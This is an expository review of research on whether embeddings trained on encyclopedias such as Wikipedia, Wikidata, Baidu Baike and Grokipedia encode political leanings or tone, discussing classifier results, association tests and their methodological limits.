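In *Unsupervised Detection of Contextualized Embedding Bias with Application to Ideology*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2022) needed neither word pairs nor party labels. They applied BERT, a Google language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence, to text from political forums on Reddit from 2013 to 2019. For each year, they took 1,000 political terms and averaged each term's vectors within each forum, so "abortion" had one vector for the socialists' forum and another for the conservatives'. They also built a network linking forums that shared many users.

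They then trained a model to predict the connections between forums from the vectors. The model could first rotate the vectors, and training penalized it for each of the 768 numbers it then used. It kept between 6 and 19 of them, depending on the year. Its predictions were almost as good as with all 768, with an average AUC of 0.692 compared with 0.698. So the part of a vector that relates to which forums share users can be very small.

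The next test by Hofmann and colleagues is a real case of the newspaper example. They plotted the two largest patterns in the full vectors from the socialists' and conservatives' forums and saw no strong clusters. Yet a logistic regression trained on the same vectors identified the forum with an average accuracy of 83% on examples left out of training, where guessing would get about 50%. The vectors therefore contained information about the forum that the plot didn't show.

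Until 2016, the few numbers that the model kept were even better at separating the two forums, with accuracies of 90% to 95%. By 2019 their accuracy had fallen to 62%, while the numbers that the model had thrown away gave 84%. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the main divide on political Reddit had changed from left versus right to supporters versus opponents of Trump. A direction that captures one political divide can therefore miss another in the same vectors.

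They also checked which pairs of opposites the kept numbers reflected most. These were mostly judgements, such as "useful" and "useless" or "biased" and "impartial", while "north" and "south" were barely reflected. As in the tweets, the political information came largely from how partisans write. An encyclopedia with a neutrality policy should contain much less of this information, so neither study is evidence that Wikipedia's vectors have a hidden political direction, though they make it reasonable to look for one. Lotan and Minkov didn't try measuring newspapers along a line between the words "Republican" and "Democratic" in Wikipedia2Vec, although this would be easy to do.

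### Predicting people's politics from the accounts they follow

Lotan and Minkov did train classifiers on all three sets of vectors, but to predict people's politics. They used an existing dataset of Twitter users whose traits crowd workers had judged from their profiles and tweets. Of the users still active in October 2020, 1,790 had a political label, about 76% of them Democrat and the rest Republican. Lotan and Minkov represented each user by the average of the vectors for the accounts that user followed. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the users and tested it on the remaining 20%.

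The AUC was 0.798 with SocialVec, 0.694 with the Wikidata vectors and 0.599 with Wikipedia2Vec. Lotan and Minkov also made vectors from up to 200 of each user's own tweets, which scored 0.654. By a rough calculation that isn't in the paper, each figure has a margin of error of 0.06 to 0.07, because the test covered only about 358 users, 86 of them Republicans. Both factual sources are therefore better than chance, and the Wikidata vectors, which came last in the ranking of outlets, are probably better than Wikipedia's here.

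SocialVec leads partly because it covers more of the accounts that users follow. The typical user followed 104 accounts with a SocialVec vector, but only 27 with a Wikipedia vector and 19 with a Wikidata vector. A third of users had fewer than ten Wikidata vectors to average. When Lotan and Minkov restricted SocialVec to entities that the factual sources also cover, its AUC fell to 0.748. Coverage thus accounts for about half of its lead over Wikidata and a quarter of its lead over Wikipedia. The remaining lead over Wikidata, 0.054, is small for a test of this size, although it is somewhat more reliable than the separate margins of error suggest because both methods were compared on the same users.

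Averaging over 20 or 30 followed accounts probably helps the factual vectors, because much of what is unrelated to politics cancels out. A political tendency too faint to detect in one account could then be enough for a classifier.

A more basic reason to be careful with these results is that every method used the same social data. A follow list already contains a lot of information about a person's politics, and the vectors only have to preserve it. Even random vectors can do this to some extent. For example, a country singer might get the random vector (0.3, −0.9) and a rapper (−0.7, 0.2). If the Republicans in the training data mostly follow the singer and the Democrats mostly follow the rapper, their average vectors will fall in different places, and a classifier can learn which place belongs to which party.

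Good vectors help mainly with accounts that few training users follow. If training users follow one country singer and a test user follows another, a classifier can apply what it learned about the first singer to the second, provided their vectors are close. Wikidata can make the vectors close because it records genres and occupations, even though it records nothing about either singer's fans. Repeating the test with a random vector for every account would show how much the real vectors contribute. Lotan and Minkov report no such comparison, so the 0.694 can't be credited to political information in Wikidata.

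### Ethnicity as a shortcut to party

The same classifiers were also much better at predicting whether crowd workers had labelled a user as white or African American than at predicting party. Because African Americans mostly support the Democrats, a classifier could get a decent score for party just by detecting ethnicity.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how decent. Suppose that a method's score for a user depends on ethnicity and otherwise has nothing to do with party. If the share of white users among Republicans exceeds the share among Democrats by *d*, then

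AUC for party = 0.5 + *d* × (AUC for ethnicity − 0.5).

The dataset doesn't include *d*, but 57% of the users with an ethnicity label were white and 24% of those with a political label were Republican. If 95% of the Republicans were white, about 45% of the Democrats would have to be white, so *d* would be 0.5. The last column of the table uses this assumption.

| Vectors | AUC for party | AUC for ethnicity | Party AUC from ethnicity alone, if *d* = 0.5 |
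|---|---|---|---|
| SocialVec | 0.798 | 0.953 | 0.73 |
| SocialVec, shared entities only | 0.748 | 0.924 | 0.71 |
| Wikidata vectors | 0.694 | 0.864 | 0.68 |
| The user's own tweets | 0.654 | 0.785 | 0.64 |
| Wikipedia2Vec | 0.599 | 0.704 | 0.60 |

On this assumption, ethnicity alone would explain nearly all of what the two factual sources achieved, but not all of what SocialVec achieved. These figures are rough. If only 85% of the Republicans were white, *d* would be about 0.37, and ethnicity alone would give the Wikidata vectors 0.63. The proportions may also be different among the users in the party test, because not every user had both labels.

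Lotan and Minkov's list of the accounts most typical of each group fits this explanation. The accounts most typical of Democrats belonged to two rappers, two television personalities and a comedian, and most of those typical of African Americans also belonged to actors, rappers and television personalities. The accounts most typical of Republicans included those of the country singer Carrie Underwood and Chick-fil-A, a fast-food chain known for its owners' conservative views.

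The labels could make the problem worse. The crowd workers labelled users without asking them how they voted. If some workers assumed that Black users were Democrats, the classifier would be scored as correct for repeating that assumption. A cleaner test would predict party among white users only, or compare each method with a classifier given only the user's ethnicity, but the paper includes neither.

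### Recovering the party of a politician

A direct test would be to train a classifier on the vectors of some politicians and check whether it could predict the party of others. No published study seems to have done this with Wikipedia2Vec or the pre-trained Wikidata vectors.

A classifier would probably work well for Wikidata. In the earlier example of two senators who differ only in party, the cosine similarity was 0.99, but the small difference between them pointed from one party's vector to the other's. Every such pair would differ in the same direction, which is enough for a classifier to tell the parties apart. Success would be unsurprising and would provide little evidence about newspapers.

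The nearest published test used a knowledge graph without turning it into vectors. Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks*, built a graph of 3 million entities from the facts in Wikipedia's infoboxes. They measured how close each member of the 112th US Congress was to each of 819 ideologies. The closeness of two entities depends on the best path between them:

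closeness = 1 / (1 + the sum of log *k* over the entities in between),

where *k* is the number of statements an entity takes part in. A path through a very general entity counts for less. If the Democratic Party takes part in 5,000 statements, a path from a senator through the party to liberalism has a closeness of 1/(1 + 8.5) = 0.11. A path through the United States, with 500,000 statements, would have 1/(1 + 13.1) = 0.07.

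Each politician thus had a list of 819 numbers, and Ciampaglia and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier to predict party from it. The AUC on politicians left out of training was between 0.96 and 1.00. The better classifier matched DW-NOMINATE, a left-right score that political scientists compute from legislators' recorded votes. When the researchers allowed only direct links between a politician and an ideology, the AUC dropped to between 0.46 and 0.66.

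They take this drop as evidence that indirect connections hold most of the information. They do, but the most useful connection may simply be that a politician's infobox names a party, whose own infobox names its ideologies. In another test in the same paper, the researchers removed the statements they were trying to predict, but they don't mention removing party membership here. If they left it in, the classifiers may have done little more than identify each politician's party by its ideologies. The result still shows that encyclopedic facts can separate the parties almost perfectly if the method of reading them suits the question.

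*Relational Learning Analysis of Social Politics using Knowledge Graph Embedding* does use vectors from a knowledge graph of Australian politics. The 2020 study found members of the Liberal Party in one cluster. It also found a Twitter user who wasn't a politician among the Greens, a party the user had expressed interest in. The clusters are suggestive, but the researchers judged them by eye on a two-dimensional projection. The data also includes tweets, so the study mixes factual and social data.

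### What Wikipedia's articles reveal about news outlets

The evidence is better for news outlets, at least about Wikipedia's text. In *What Was Written vs. Who Read It*, Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 864 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had labelled left, centre or right. One classifier used only a BERT vector of roughly the first 500 words and word fragments of the outlet's Wikipedia article. Its accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 40.4% for always choosing the most common label, "right".

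This is as good as the result from one kind of audience data. Baly and colleagues also tried the self-descriptions of up to 5,000 Twitter followers per outlet, which gave 65.4%. The outlets' own articles gave 79.8%. Facebook's estimates of the politics of each outlet's audience gave only 43.9%, so audience data isn't always a good guide to an outlet's label.

The Wikipedia result is better than it looks, because only 61.2% of the outlets had an article. The rest got a vector of zeros, so the classifier could only guess their leaning. If 40% of those guesses were correct, the accuracy for outlets with an article must have been about 82%. If 60% of the outlets without an article were on the political right, and the classifier put all of them there, the accuracy for outlets with an article would be about 70%.

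So Wikipedia does contain information about the politics of news outlets, and a suitable method can extract it. This doesn't contradict the poor ranking from Wikipedia2Vec, because the two tests differed in three ways. Baly and colleagues left out outlets labelled centre-left or centre-right, which made the task easier. Their labels describe what an outlet publishes, whereas Pew ranked audiences. And BERT turned the opening of each article into a vector directly, so an early phrase such as "conservative news website" could have a large effect. Wikipedia2Vec blends such phrases with every other mention of the outlet's name and with its links.

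Training a classifier on Wikipedia2Vec's vectors for these outlets would show whether the blending destroys the political information or only makes it hard to detect with cosine similarity. The data for such a test exists. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) uses a similar set of 859 outlets with political bias labels and builds outlet vectors from audience overlap. Researchers could therefore compare factual and audience vectors for hundreds of the same outlets and still hold some back for testing.

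### Ideology labels as data

The clearest success with encyclopedic data does not use embeddings. The political scientists Michael Herrmann and Holger Döring placed more than 2,100 parties around the world on a left-right scale using only labels from the infoboxes of the parties' Wikipedia articles. Editors list ideologies there, such as "liberalism", and often a position, such as "centre-left". *Party positions from Wikipedia tags (July 2022)* (2022) is a later version of the estimates.

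Their model resembles Barberá's for Twitter. The probability that party *i* has ideology label *j* is

σ(α − β × (position of *i* − position of *j*)²),

where α depends on how common the label is and β on how much distance matters for it. Fitting the model to all the parties moves labels that often occur together, such as socialism and social democracy, close to each other. A label such as "regionalism", which parties of many kinds have, gets a low β and hardly affects anyone's position.

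The only left-right information given to the first version of the model was which end of the scale was which. It still put communism, socialism, social democracy, liberalism and conservatism in the familiar order. A second version added the explicit positions, which editors choose mostly from seven categories between far left and far right. Herrmann and Döring compared both versions with two expert surveys. In each of the four comparisons, the correlation was above 0.9 in at least half of the countries and above 0.75 in three quarters.

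The estimates are also fairly stable. Over 15 weeks in 2019, editors changed the labels of 279 parties in the second version. The estimated positions of these parties moved by 0.17 on average, and only 13 moved by 0.5 or more, which is roughly the distance between neighbouring categories.

Wikipedia2Vec skips these labels, and the Wikidata vectors mix the equivalent statements with everything else. Someone who reads the statements directly can treat them more carefully. For example, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) assigned a large number of politicians the political alignment that Wikidata records for their parties. Wikidata connects Donald Trump with the Republican, Democratic and Reform parties, among others, so the researchers used its rankings and end dates to pick the right one. France's Renaissance party has three alignments, centre-left,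 centre and centre-right, which they averaged to centre.

Labels work this well because they state the fact the researchers want. They state it for parties, and for politicians through their parties, but not for newspapers' audiences.

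## Political tone in vectors trained on encyclopedias

Vectors that are bad at showing which outlets share supporters can still reflect the tone of the text they were trained on. If Wikipedia's articles are harsher about one party, unfavourable words will appear more often near the names of that party's politicians, and training will move the vectors for those names and words closer together. Most of the evidence comes from association tests, which measure how close political words or names are to words of praise and blame.

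### Placing praise and blame on a political axis

One version of the test starts with two groups of words, one for liberals and one for conservatives. A program adds up the vectors in each group and scales each sum to length 1 to get two poles. It then subtracts the conservative pole from the liberal one and scales the result to length 1 to get an axis. The dot product of this axis with another word's vector is positive if the word is closer to the liberal pole and negative if closer to the conservative one.

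Suppose the liberal pole is at (0.8, 0.6) and the conservative pole at (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, because both consist of political words. Subtracting the conservative pole from the liberal one removes most of what they share and leaves (0.2, −0.2), or about (0.71, −0.71) after scaling. If "honest" is at (0.96, 0.28) and "corrupt" at (0.28, 0.96), they score 0.48 and −0.48 on this axis.

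The last step is to take a long list of words that people have labelled positive or negative, score each word by its position on a line between two political camps, and calculate the Spearman correlation between labels and scores. A correlation of zero means that neither camp is more closely associated with positive words than the other. Lotan and Minkov used almost the same arithmetic to rank news outlets on a line between two presidents.

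Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, applied the test to seven popular sets of pre-trained word vectors, using 3,623 labelled words from the Harvard General Inquirer, a dictionary for analysing texts. In all seven, the positive words leaned towards the liberal pole and the negative words towards the conservative one. Sixteen other word lists showed a mild to moderate lean in the same direction. Removing a random quarter of the words that define the poles hardly changed the results, so the results don't depend on one or two odd word choices.

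With 3,623 words, a correlation of about 0.04 is statistically significant at the 1% level, before any correction for running many tests, so significance alone is weak evidence. The agreement between word lists and between sets of vectors is better evidence.

Negative words can describe either suffering or bad character. The lists often count both "sufferer" and "uncompassionate" as negative, for example. Rozado therefore compared the political axis with 3,872 pairs of opposites, such as "unintelligent" and "intelligent". The conservative pole was associated with negative descriptions of character, such as "intolerant", "uneducated" and "narrowminded", and the liberal pole with positive ones, such as "tolerant", "generous" and "broad-minded".

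Part of this may come from the ordinary meanings of words. "Liberal" also means generous or broad-minded, so a pole that contains the word could be close to "generous" even if the training text never mentioned politics. Politicians' names don't have this problem, though they have others.

Only two of the seven sets used Wikipedia, and both mixed it with news and other text. The rest came from Google News, tweets or Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Across all the axes Rozado tested, from age to religion, the results for different sets had an average correlation of 0.77. The political tone is evidently common in many kinds of English text, so these results can't show that an encyclopedia has more or less of it than other sources.

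In the same study, the positions of professions on a political axis in the Google News vectors correlated mildly with how much people in each profession gave to Democrats and Republicans. Ordinary text can therefore contain some information about which party people in a profession support, although this correlation was much weaker than the one between positions on a gender axis and the share of women in each profession.

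### A model trained only on Wikipedia

Rozado (2024) tested Wikipedia alone in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The report covers 1,628 political terms, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and organisations. Rozado took them mainly from existing lists to avoid picking convenient examples.

The main analysis uses ratings of text instead of vectors. Rozado collected paragraphs mentioning each term from the October 2022 English Wikipedia and had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 rate up to 200 mentions of each term as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Right-leaning names had lower average ratings than left-leaning ones among recent US presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, state governors, journalists and news organisations, and among prime ministers of Western countries. There was no real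 difference between left and right for British members of parliament or American think tanks. Rozado calls the overall tendency mild to moderate.

The finding on news organisations means Wikipedia writes somewhat more favourably about left-leaning outlets. That isn't enough to rank individual outlets, because tone varies a great deal within each side. Among the prime ministers, Tony Abbott of Australia had the most negative average, and Scott Morrison, who led the same centre-right party, was roughly tied for the most positive.

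For the second analysis, Rozado trained word2vec only on the text of Wikipedia's articles. The program first joined each name into one word, such as "Barack_Obama". It then used continuous bag of words (CBOW), the reverse of skip-gram, to predict each word from up to ten neighbours on either side. Each vector had 300 numbers. Rozado combined the vectors of the left-leaning names in each group into one pole and those of the right-leaning names into another, then compared both poles with 878 positive and 878 negative words from a standard list.

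In most groups, positive words were closer to left-leaning names and negative words to right-leaning ones. This is the most direct evidence that vectors trained on an encyclopedia's text can carry political tone. Wikipedia2Vec learns from the same kind of sentences, so its vectors probably carry some of that tone too. But it also learns from links between articles, which contain no praise or blame and may dilute the tone.

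Rozado repeated the measurements with embeddings from OpenAI. Names positioned more favourably in the Wikipedia vectors tended to be positioned more favourably in OpenAI's too, with a mild to moderate correlation. Rozado concludes that Wikipedia's tone is probably passing into OpenAI's models, since OpenAI has used Wikipedia as training data before. He concedes that something else could influence both.

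The earlier study makes that alternative quite likely. Vectors trained on Google News, tweets and web pages agreed closely with one another, even though none was trained on another's text. A model trained on a large amount of English text would probably correlate with Wikipedia's vectors even if it had never used Wikipedia. The embeddings are also only indirect evidence about ChatGPT, because they came from text-embedding-3-large, a separate OpenAI product.

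The political tone of what chatbots write seems to depend more on the training that turns a model into a chatbot than on the text it first learned from, such as Wikipedia. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) had language models write about 290 public figures and used another model to rate the results. Chatbots wrote more favourably about figures on the left. Base models, which have not had the chatbot training, leaned the same way but much less.

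### Unfavourable facts and ambiguous names

Neutral reporting can put negative words near a name. An article on a senator who resigned after an indictment has to contain "indictment", whatever its author thinks of the senator. *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Bayer, 2024), a review in The Signpost of Rozado's report, reproduces GPT-3.5's ratings of mentions of the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank in Connecticut. GPT-3.5 rated one mention negative, apparently because the sentence reported that a trade union had often clashed with the institute. It rated another positive that only named the institute's president and described her career.

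Rozado told GPT-3.5 to rate the sentiment towards the name, not the mood of the paragraph, which should prevent some of these errors. But as Bayer points out, Rozado didn't compare the ratings with those of human experts, so the error rate is unknown. The objection applies even more strongly to the word2vec model, because it can't distinguish criticism of a politician from mentions of a crime the politician condemned.

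GPT-3.5 may also have its own political bias. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* found that language models consistently rated right-wing and far-right politicians more negatively than those on the left and in the centre. Such a bias could create part of the gap, or all of it if the gap is small. It can't affect the word2vec results, because people compiled that word list and word2vec learned its vectors by predicting words in Wikipedia's text. The two analyses found a gap in the same direction despite having partly different weaknesses, so it is less likely that either result is purely an artefact.

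Random errors would tend to hide a gap between parties. Negative facts create a gap only if Wikipedia reports more of them about one party, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that would be a bias. Bayer notes that Rozado treats equal average sentiment as neutral, while editors are supposed to reflect reliable sources under Wikipedia's neutrality policy. If those sources are more critical of Republicans, an article that follows the policy will be too. Bayer compares this with Wikipedia's list of winners of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, which is 97% male because the winners are.

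*Wikipedia's "moderate yet systematic" liberal citation bias* (Bayer, 2023) describes a study that found a moderate liberal lean in the news outlets that English Wikipedia cites. Editors could summarise each news article faithfully and still pass on its tone. Whatever the cause of the tone, names end up near the same words, so the cause makes little difference to someone who uses the vectors. But it matters a lot to anyone who wants to fix the problem, because rewording Wikipedia articles won't help much if the tone comes from the facts that editors choose to include.

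Comparing the parties may also be too crude. Bayer suggests that polarised politicians might attract more negative coverage, and that Republicans in Congress have moved further from the centre than Democrats, though this is disputed. DW-NOMINATE, the left-right score based on votes in Congress, could be used to test the explanation. Roughly, the method assumes that members usually vote for whichever of a vote's two outcomes is closer to their own position, and finds the positions of members and outcomes that best fit the real votes. Members' scores run from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. If Democrats and Republicans equally far from the centre had the same average tone, polarisation could explain the gap.

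Eight of the ten groups of people and organisations were American, so the results may not apply to politics elsewhere. Bayer cites a study by Kerkhof and Münster (2019) that found a small to medium coverage bias against centre-left members of parliament in Germany and France. Coverage is a different measure from sentiment, but the finding is a reason not to assume that Wikipedia favours the left everywhere.

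Shared names cause a more technical problem. Rozado searched for each politician by full name and by title, and admits that "President Bush" could mean either the father or the son, and "Senator Kennedy" either a Republican from Louisiana or the late Democrat from Massachusetts. Rozado considers such cases too rare to matter much overall, but suggests that people who share a politician's name may have affected the results for British members of parliament. If a Conservative member has the same name as a popular footballer, and three quarters of the mentions are of the footballer, the vector will mostly reflect football, and any political tone will shrink to about a quarter of its size.

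Entity vectors largely avoid mixing up people who share a name, because the links in Wikipedia's text identify the person. Repeating the association test with Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors for the same politicians would show how much shared names contribute to the gap, or to its absence in Britain.

### Censorship in a Chinese encyclopedia

The clearest case of political tone in encyclopedia vectors comes from China, where the government has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015. Most people there use Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that reviews edits before publishing them, requires editors to register under their real names, and accepts only government media as sources for sensitive pages. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word vectors trained on the two encyclopedias. Other researchers had trained both sets as 300-dimensional word2vec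 vectors.

For a political word *t*, such as "election", Yang and Roberts calculated

s(*t*) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words.

They did this for groups of related words in both encyclopedias. A group's effect size is its average score in Baidu Baike minus its average score in Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Before computing the scores, they centred both sets of vectors on zero, because shifting all the vectors in one set the same way would shrink the angles between them and make their cosines no longer comparable with those in the other set.

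Yang and Roberts used two lists of positive and negative words. One reflects the themes of Chinese Communist Party propaganda, with positive words about stability and prosperity and negative words about chaos and decline. The other contains general words of praise and criticism. In the table, a negative number means that Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia.

| Group of words | Stability against chaos | General praise against criticism |
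|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Election | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Figures the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Figures the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

Most of the differences are in the direction one would expect from censorship, and the largest concern the party. But the result can depend on the word list. Freedom is more closely associated with chaos in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but not with criticism in general, so an audit that used only the general list would have missed this difference.

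Dissidents and other figures whom the party denounces are much closer to words for chaos in vectors trained on Baidu Baike than in those trained on Chinese Wikipedia, but they are also closer to general words of praise. Yang and Roberts think this is because Baidu Baike contains so little about them. Twelve of the 18 figures have more pages linking to them in Chinese Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike has about 16 times as many entries. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry for Wu'erkaixi, a well-known activist, the site returned an error. An association test can miss censorship this thorough, because a vector trained on so little data may have a position that is mostly noise.

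The differences also affect programs that use the vectors. Yang and Roberts trained classifiers to label Chinese news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the source of the word vectors, and tested them on about 9,200 positive and negative headlines that contained the political words. Accuracy was almost the same with either source (83% for Baidu Baike and 82% for Wikipedia with the best type of classifier), but the errors differed. One headline quoted Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human coders and a simple classifier with Wikipedia vectors labelled it positive, while the same classifier with Baidu Baike vectors labelled it negative.

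Better classifiers reduced the problem. For headlines about freedom, the estimated difference was 0.13 with the simplest classifier and 0.04 with the best. For headlines about elections, the best classifier showed no significant difference. A stronger classifier can presumably learn more from the headlines themselves and depend less on the tone of its vectors.

Yang and Roberts can't attribute all the differences between the Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia vectors to censorship, because the two encyclopedias also have different editors, sizes and subjects. Vectors trained on the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, mostly differed from Wikipedia's in the same directions as Baidu Baike's did, which suggests that official influence explains much of the difference. Whatever the cause, two encyclopedias in the same language produced vectors with different political tones, so a source's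 stated purpose of recording facts doesn't determine its political tone.

### Why tweets can look less biased

In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) found that GloVe vectors trained on tweets were less biased than GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia on all ten tests in the Word Embedding Association Test. Four of the effects for the tweet vectors were not statistically significant. Each test compares two groups of words with two groups of attributes. One measures whether men's names are closer to career words and women's names to family words, and its effect size was 1.8 for Wikipedia and 1.2 for tweets.

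Eight of the ten tests cover gender, ethnicity, age and illness, and none covers party politics. The other two test whether flowers are more pleasant than insects and musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, which nobody would call prejudice. On these two, the effect sizes were 1.4 and 1.5 for Wikipedia but 1.2 and 1.0 for tweets. The tweet vectors were therefore also worse at representing associations that almost everyone shares, and may simply be noisier.

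Figures from Rozado fit this explanation. A set of GloVe vectors trained on tweets averaged 0.36 on nine standard tests of quality, the lowest of the seven sets, while a set trained on Wikipedia and news averaged 0.47. The tweet vectors still placed negative words nearer to conservatives. A source can therefore look relatively unbiased on social tests and still carry political tone.

Knoche, Popović and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying biases in politically biased Wikis through word embeddings*, compared wikis with different ideologies. According to a summary in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* (2022), all the wikis had similar biases on gender, race and religion, though to varying degrees. Sites that disagree about politics can evidently share many social stereotypes, so the standard tests for those stereotypes are a poor guide to a source's politics.

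Tweets show what people write, not whom they follow, so these results are no evidence that SocialVec contains less political information than Wikipedia's vectors.

The training method can matter as much as the source. Lauscher and Glavaš found that GloVe, trained on Wikipedia, placed European American names closer to pleasant words than it placed African American names, with effect sizes of 1.16 to 1.40 on three tests. With CBOW, which Rozado used in 2024, the effects on the same text were between −0.28 and −0.36 and not significant. An association test on one set of vectors therefore can't show by itself how biased the text is. Rozado's Wikipedia results would be more convincing if they also held with skip-gram and GloVe.

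### Grokipedia and the wording of biographies

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its language model Grok writes, and presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Researchers can compare the tone of the two encyclopedias on the same subjects. Studies of Grokipedia so far have examined its text, not vectors trained on it, but they show what the training data for such vectors would be like.

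Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost all of the 885,279 articles available when Grokipedia launched. Of these, 56% carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers split the articles on both sites into short passages, turned each passage into a vector with a ready-made Google model, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the others. Articles on controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia's than other articles did.

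Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that this measure can miss a one-word change that alters how a reader understands an event. Two passages about the same senator share most of their words and facts, so their vectors will be close even if only one is favorable to the senator.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, measured tone more directly by having four language models rate the articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world, from −2 for strongly biased against the person to 2 for strongly biased in favour. They related the ratings to experts' assessments of each politician's party. Wikipedia was slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality and immigration, but a party's economic position had no significant effect. Grokipedia clearly favoured the economic right. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less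 neutral than Wikipedia.

The statistical model explained 5.9% of the variation in the ratings of Wikipedia and 22.0% in those of Grokipedia. Ideology alone must have explained less than 5.9% for Wikipedia, because the statistical model also accounted for which of the four language models gave each rating, and Claude's ratings of Wikipedia were on average about 0.35 higher than Mistral's. If these ratings are roughly right, the tone of a Wikipedia biography is a very weak guide to its subject's ideology, and vectors that learned only this tone would also be a very weak guide.

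Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, studied American politicians in November 2026, just after the midterm elections. They used a classifier that separately estimates the probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is the average conservative probability across its sentences minus the average liberal probability.

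For the 1,022 politicians with a DW-NOMINATE score, lean rose with the score on both sites, with a slope of 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia. If one senator scores 0.5 higher than another, the lean of their article will on average be about 0.11 higher on Wikipedia and 0.22 higher on Grokipedia.

The difference in lean between the two sites is about

0.067 + 0.227 × DW-NOMINATE score.

A Republican at 0.5 therefore moves right by 0.18. The formula gives zero at a score of about −0.30, so Democrats to the left of that point tend to move left and more moderate Democrats tend to move right. These opposite shifts explain why Koch and Posztos found almost no change for the average Democrat, although many individual articles had changed. They conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates each politician's position instead of simply favouring Republicans.

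The classifier can't distinguish an author who takes sides from one who describes a politician's positions. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law banning abortion once a fetal heartbeat can be detected. Wikipedia's sentence reports only the signing, and the classifier puts the probability that its author supports conservatives at 0.000005. Grokipedia's sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the probability is 0.9999996. "Pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself, which suggests sympathy, but the phrase also states a fact about DeWine's politics that an opponent might mention.

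A made-up example shows how this could affect the slopes. Suppose an article on a conservative senator has 100 sentences, of which 20 neutrally describe conservative positions. If the classifier gives each of these a probability of 0.6 for supporting conservatives, and all other probabilities are zero, the article's lean is 0.12. If another encyclopedia's article of the same length has 40 such sentences, its lean is 0.24, although neither article takes a side. Koch and Posztos found about the same ratio between the slopes among articles of similar length, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because articles of equal length can give different amounts of space to politics. They say that only labelling individual sentences could distinguish taking a side from covering politics more.

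The slope also can't confirm or refute Rozado's finding about Wikipedia, because if every article were slightly more favorable to liberals, all the leans would fall by a similar amount and the slope would stay the same. Koch and Posztos don't interpret the absolute level of lean, because the classifier gives very low probabilities for encyclopedic prose.

Word vectors, like the classifier, would have difficulty telling praise from information, since "pro-life" becomes a neighbour of DeWine's name in either case. Training word2vec on matched biographies from both encyclopedias would show whether Grokipedia's wording also separates the parties more sharply in vectors. Running Rozado's association test on those vectors would show whether the added words are mostly political labels or mostly praise and blame.

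## Adding political knowledge to factual vectors

Adding political data to a system that uses general factual vectors should hardly improve it if the vectors already contain enough political information. Researchers have measured the effect of such additions in several systems that judge the politics of articles, outlets or legislators. However, a new system often also has a better language model or more labelled examples than the one before it, so the added political data may not account for all of the improvement.

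### A knowledge graph of American politics

In *KGAP*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2021) considered existing knowledge graphs too generic for judging the slant of news articles, so they built their own. It has 1,071 entities and 10,703 statements about American politics since 2015. Most of the statements are of a kind also found in Wikidata, such as "Ted Cruz, from, Texas". The others link legislators to liberal or conservative values, using scorecards from the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, and Heritage Action, a conservative campaign group. Both groups grade legislators from 0 to 100. A grade of at least 90 became "strongly favor" and one below 10 became "strongly oppose", with three steps in between. One example is "Ted Cruz, strongly oppose, liberal values".

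KGAP trains TransE on this graph and then turns each article into a small graph of its own. Each paragraph has a vector from the language model RoBERTa. It is linked to the paragraphs before and after it and to the politicians it mentions, whose vectors come from TransE. A neural network passes information along these links and predicts the article's slant. If an article criticises three people, for example, the prediction can reflect that all three are Republicans.

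Feng and colleagues used two sets of articles. SemEval has 645, which the system has to classify as hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) or not. AllSides has 10,385, which it has to label left, centre or right. The table shows the accuracy with the political graph, with three general graphs and with no links to entities. YAGO is the most relevant general graph here because its fourth version is largely a cleaned-up Wikidata.

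| Version of KGAP | SemEval | AllSides |
|---|---|---|
| No links to entities | 86.7% | 85.5% |
| YAGO | 87.3% | 85.2% |
| ConceptNet | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Freebase | 88.0% | 85.8% |
| Political graph | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Political graph, DistMult instead of TransE | 88.5% | 84.5% |
| Political graph, simpler neural network | 89.2% | 87.0% |

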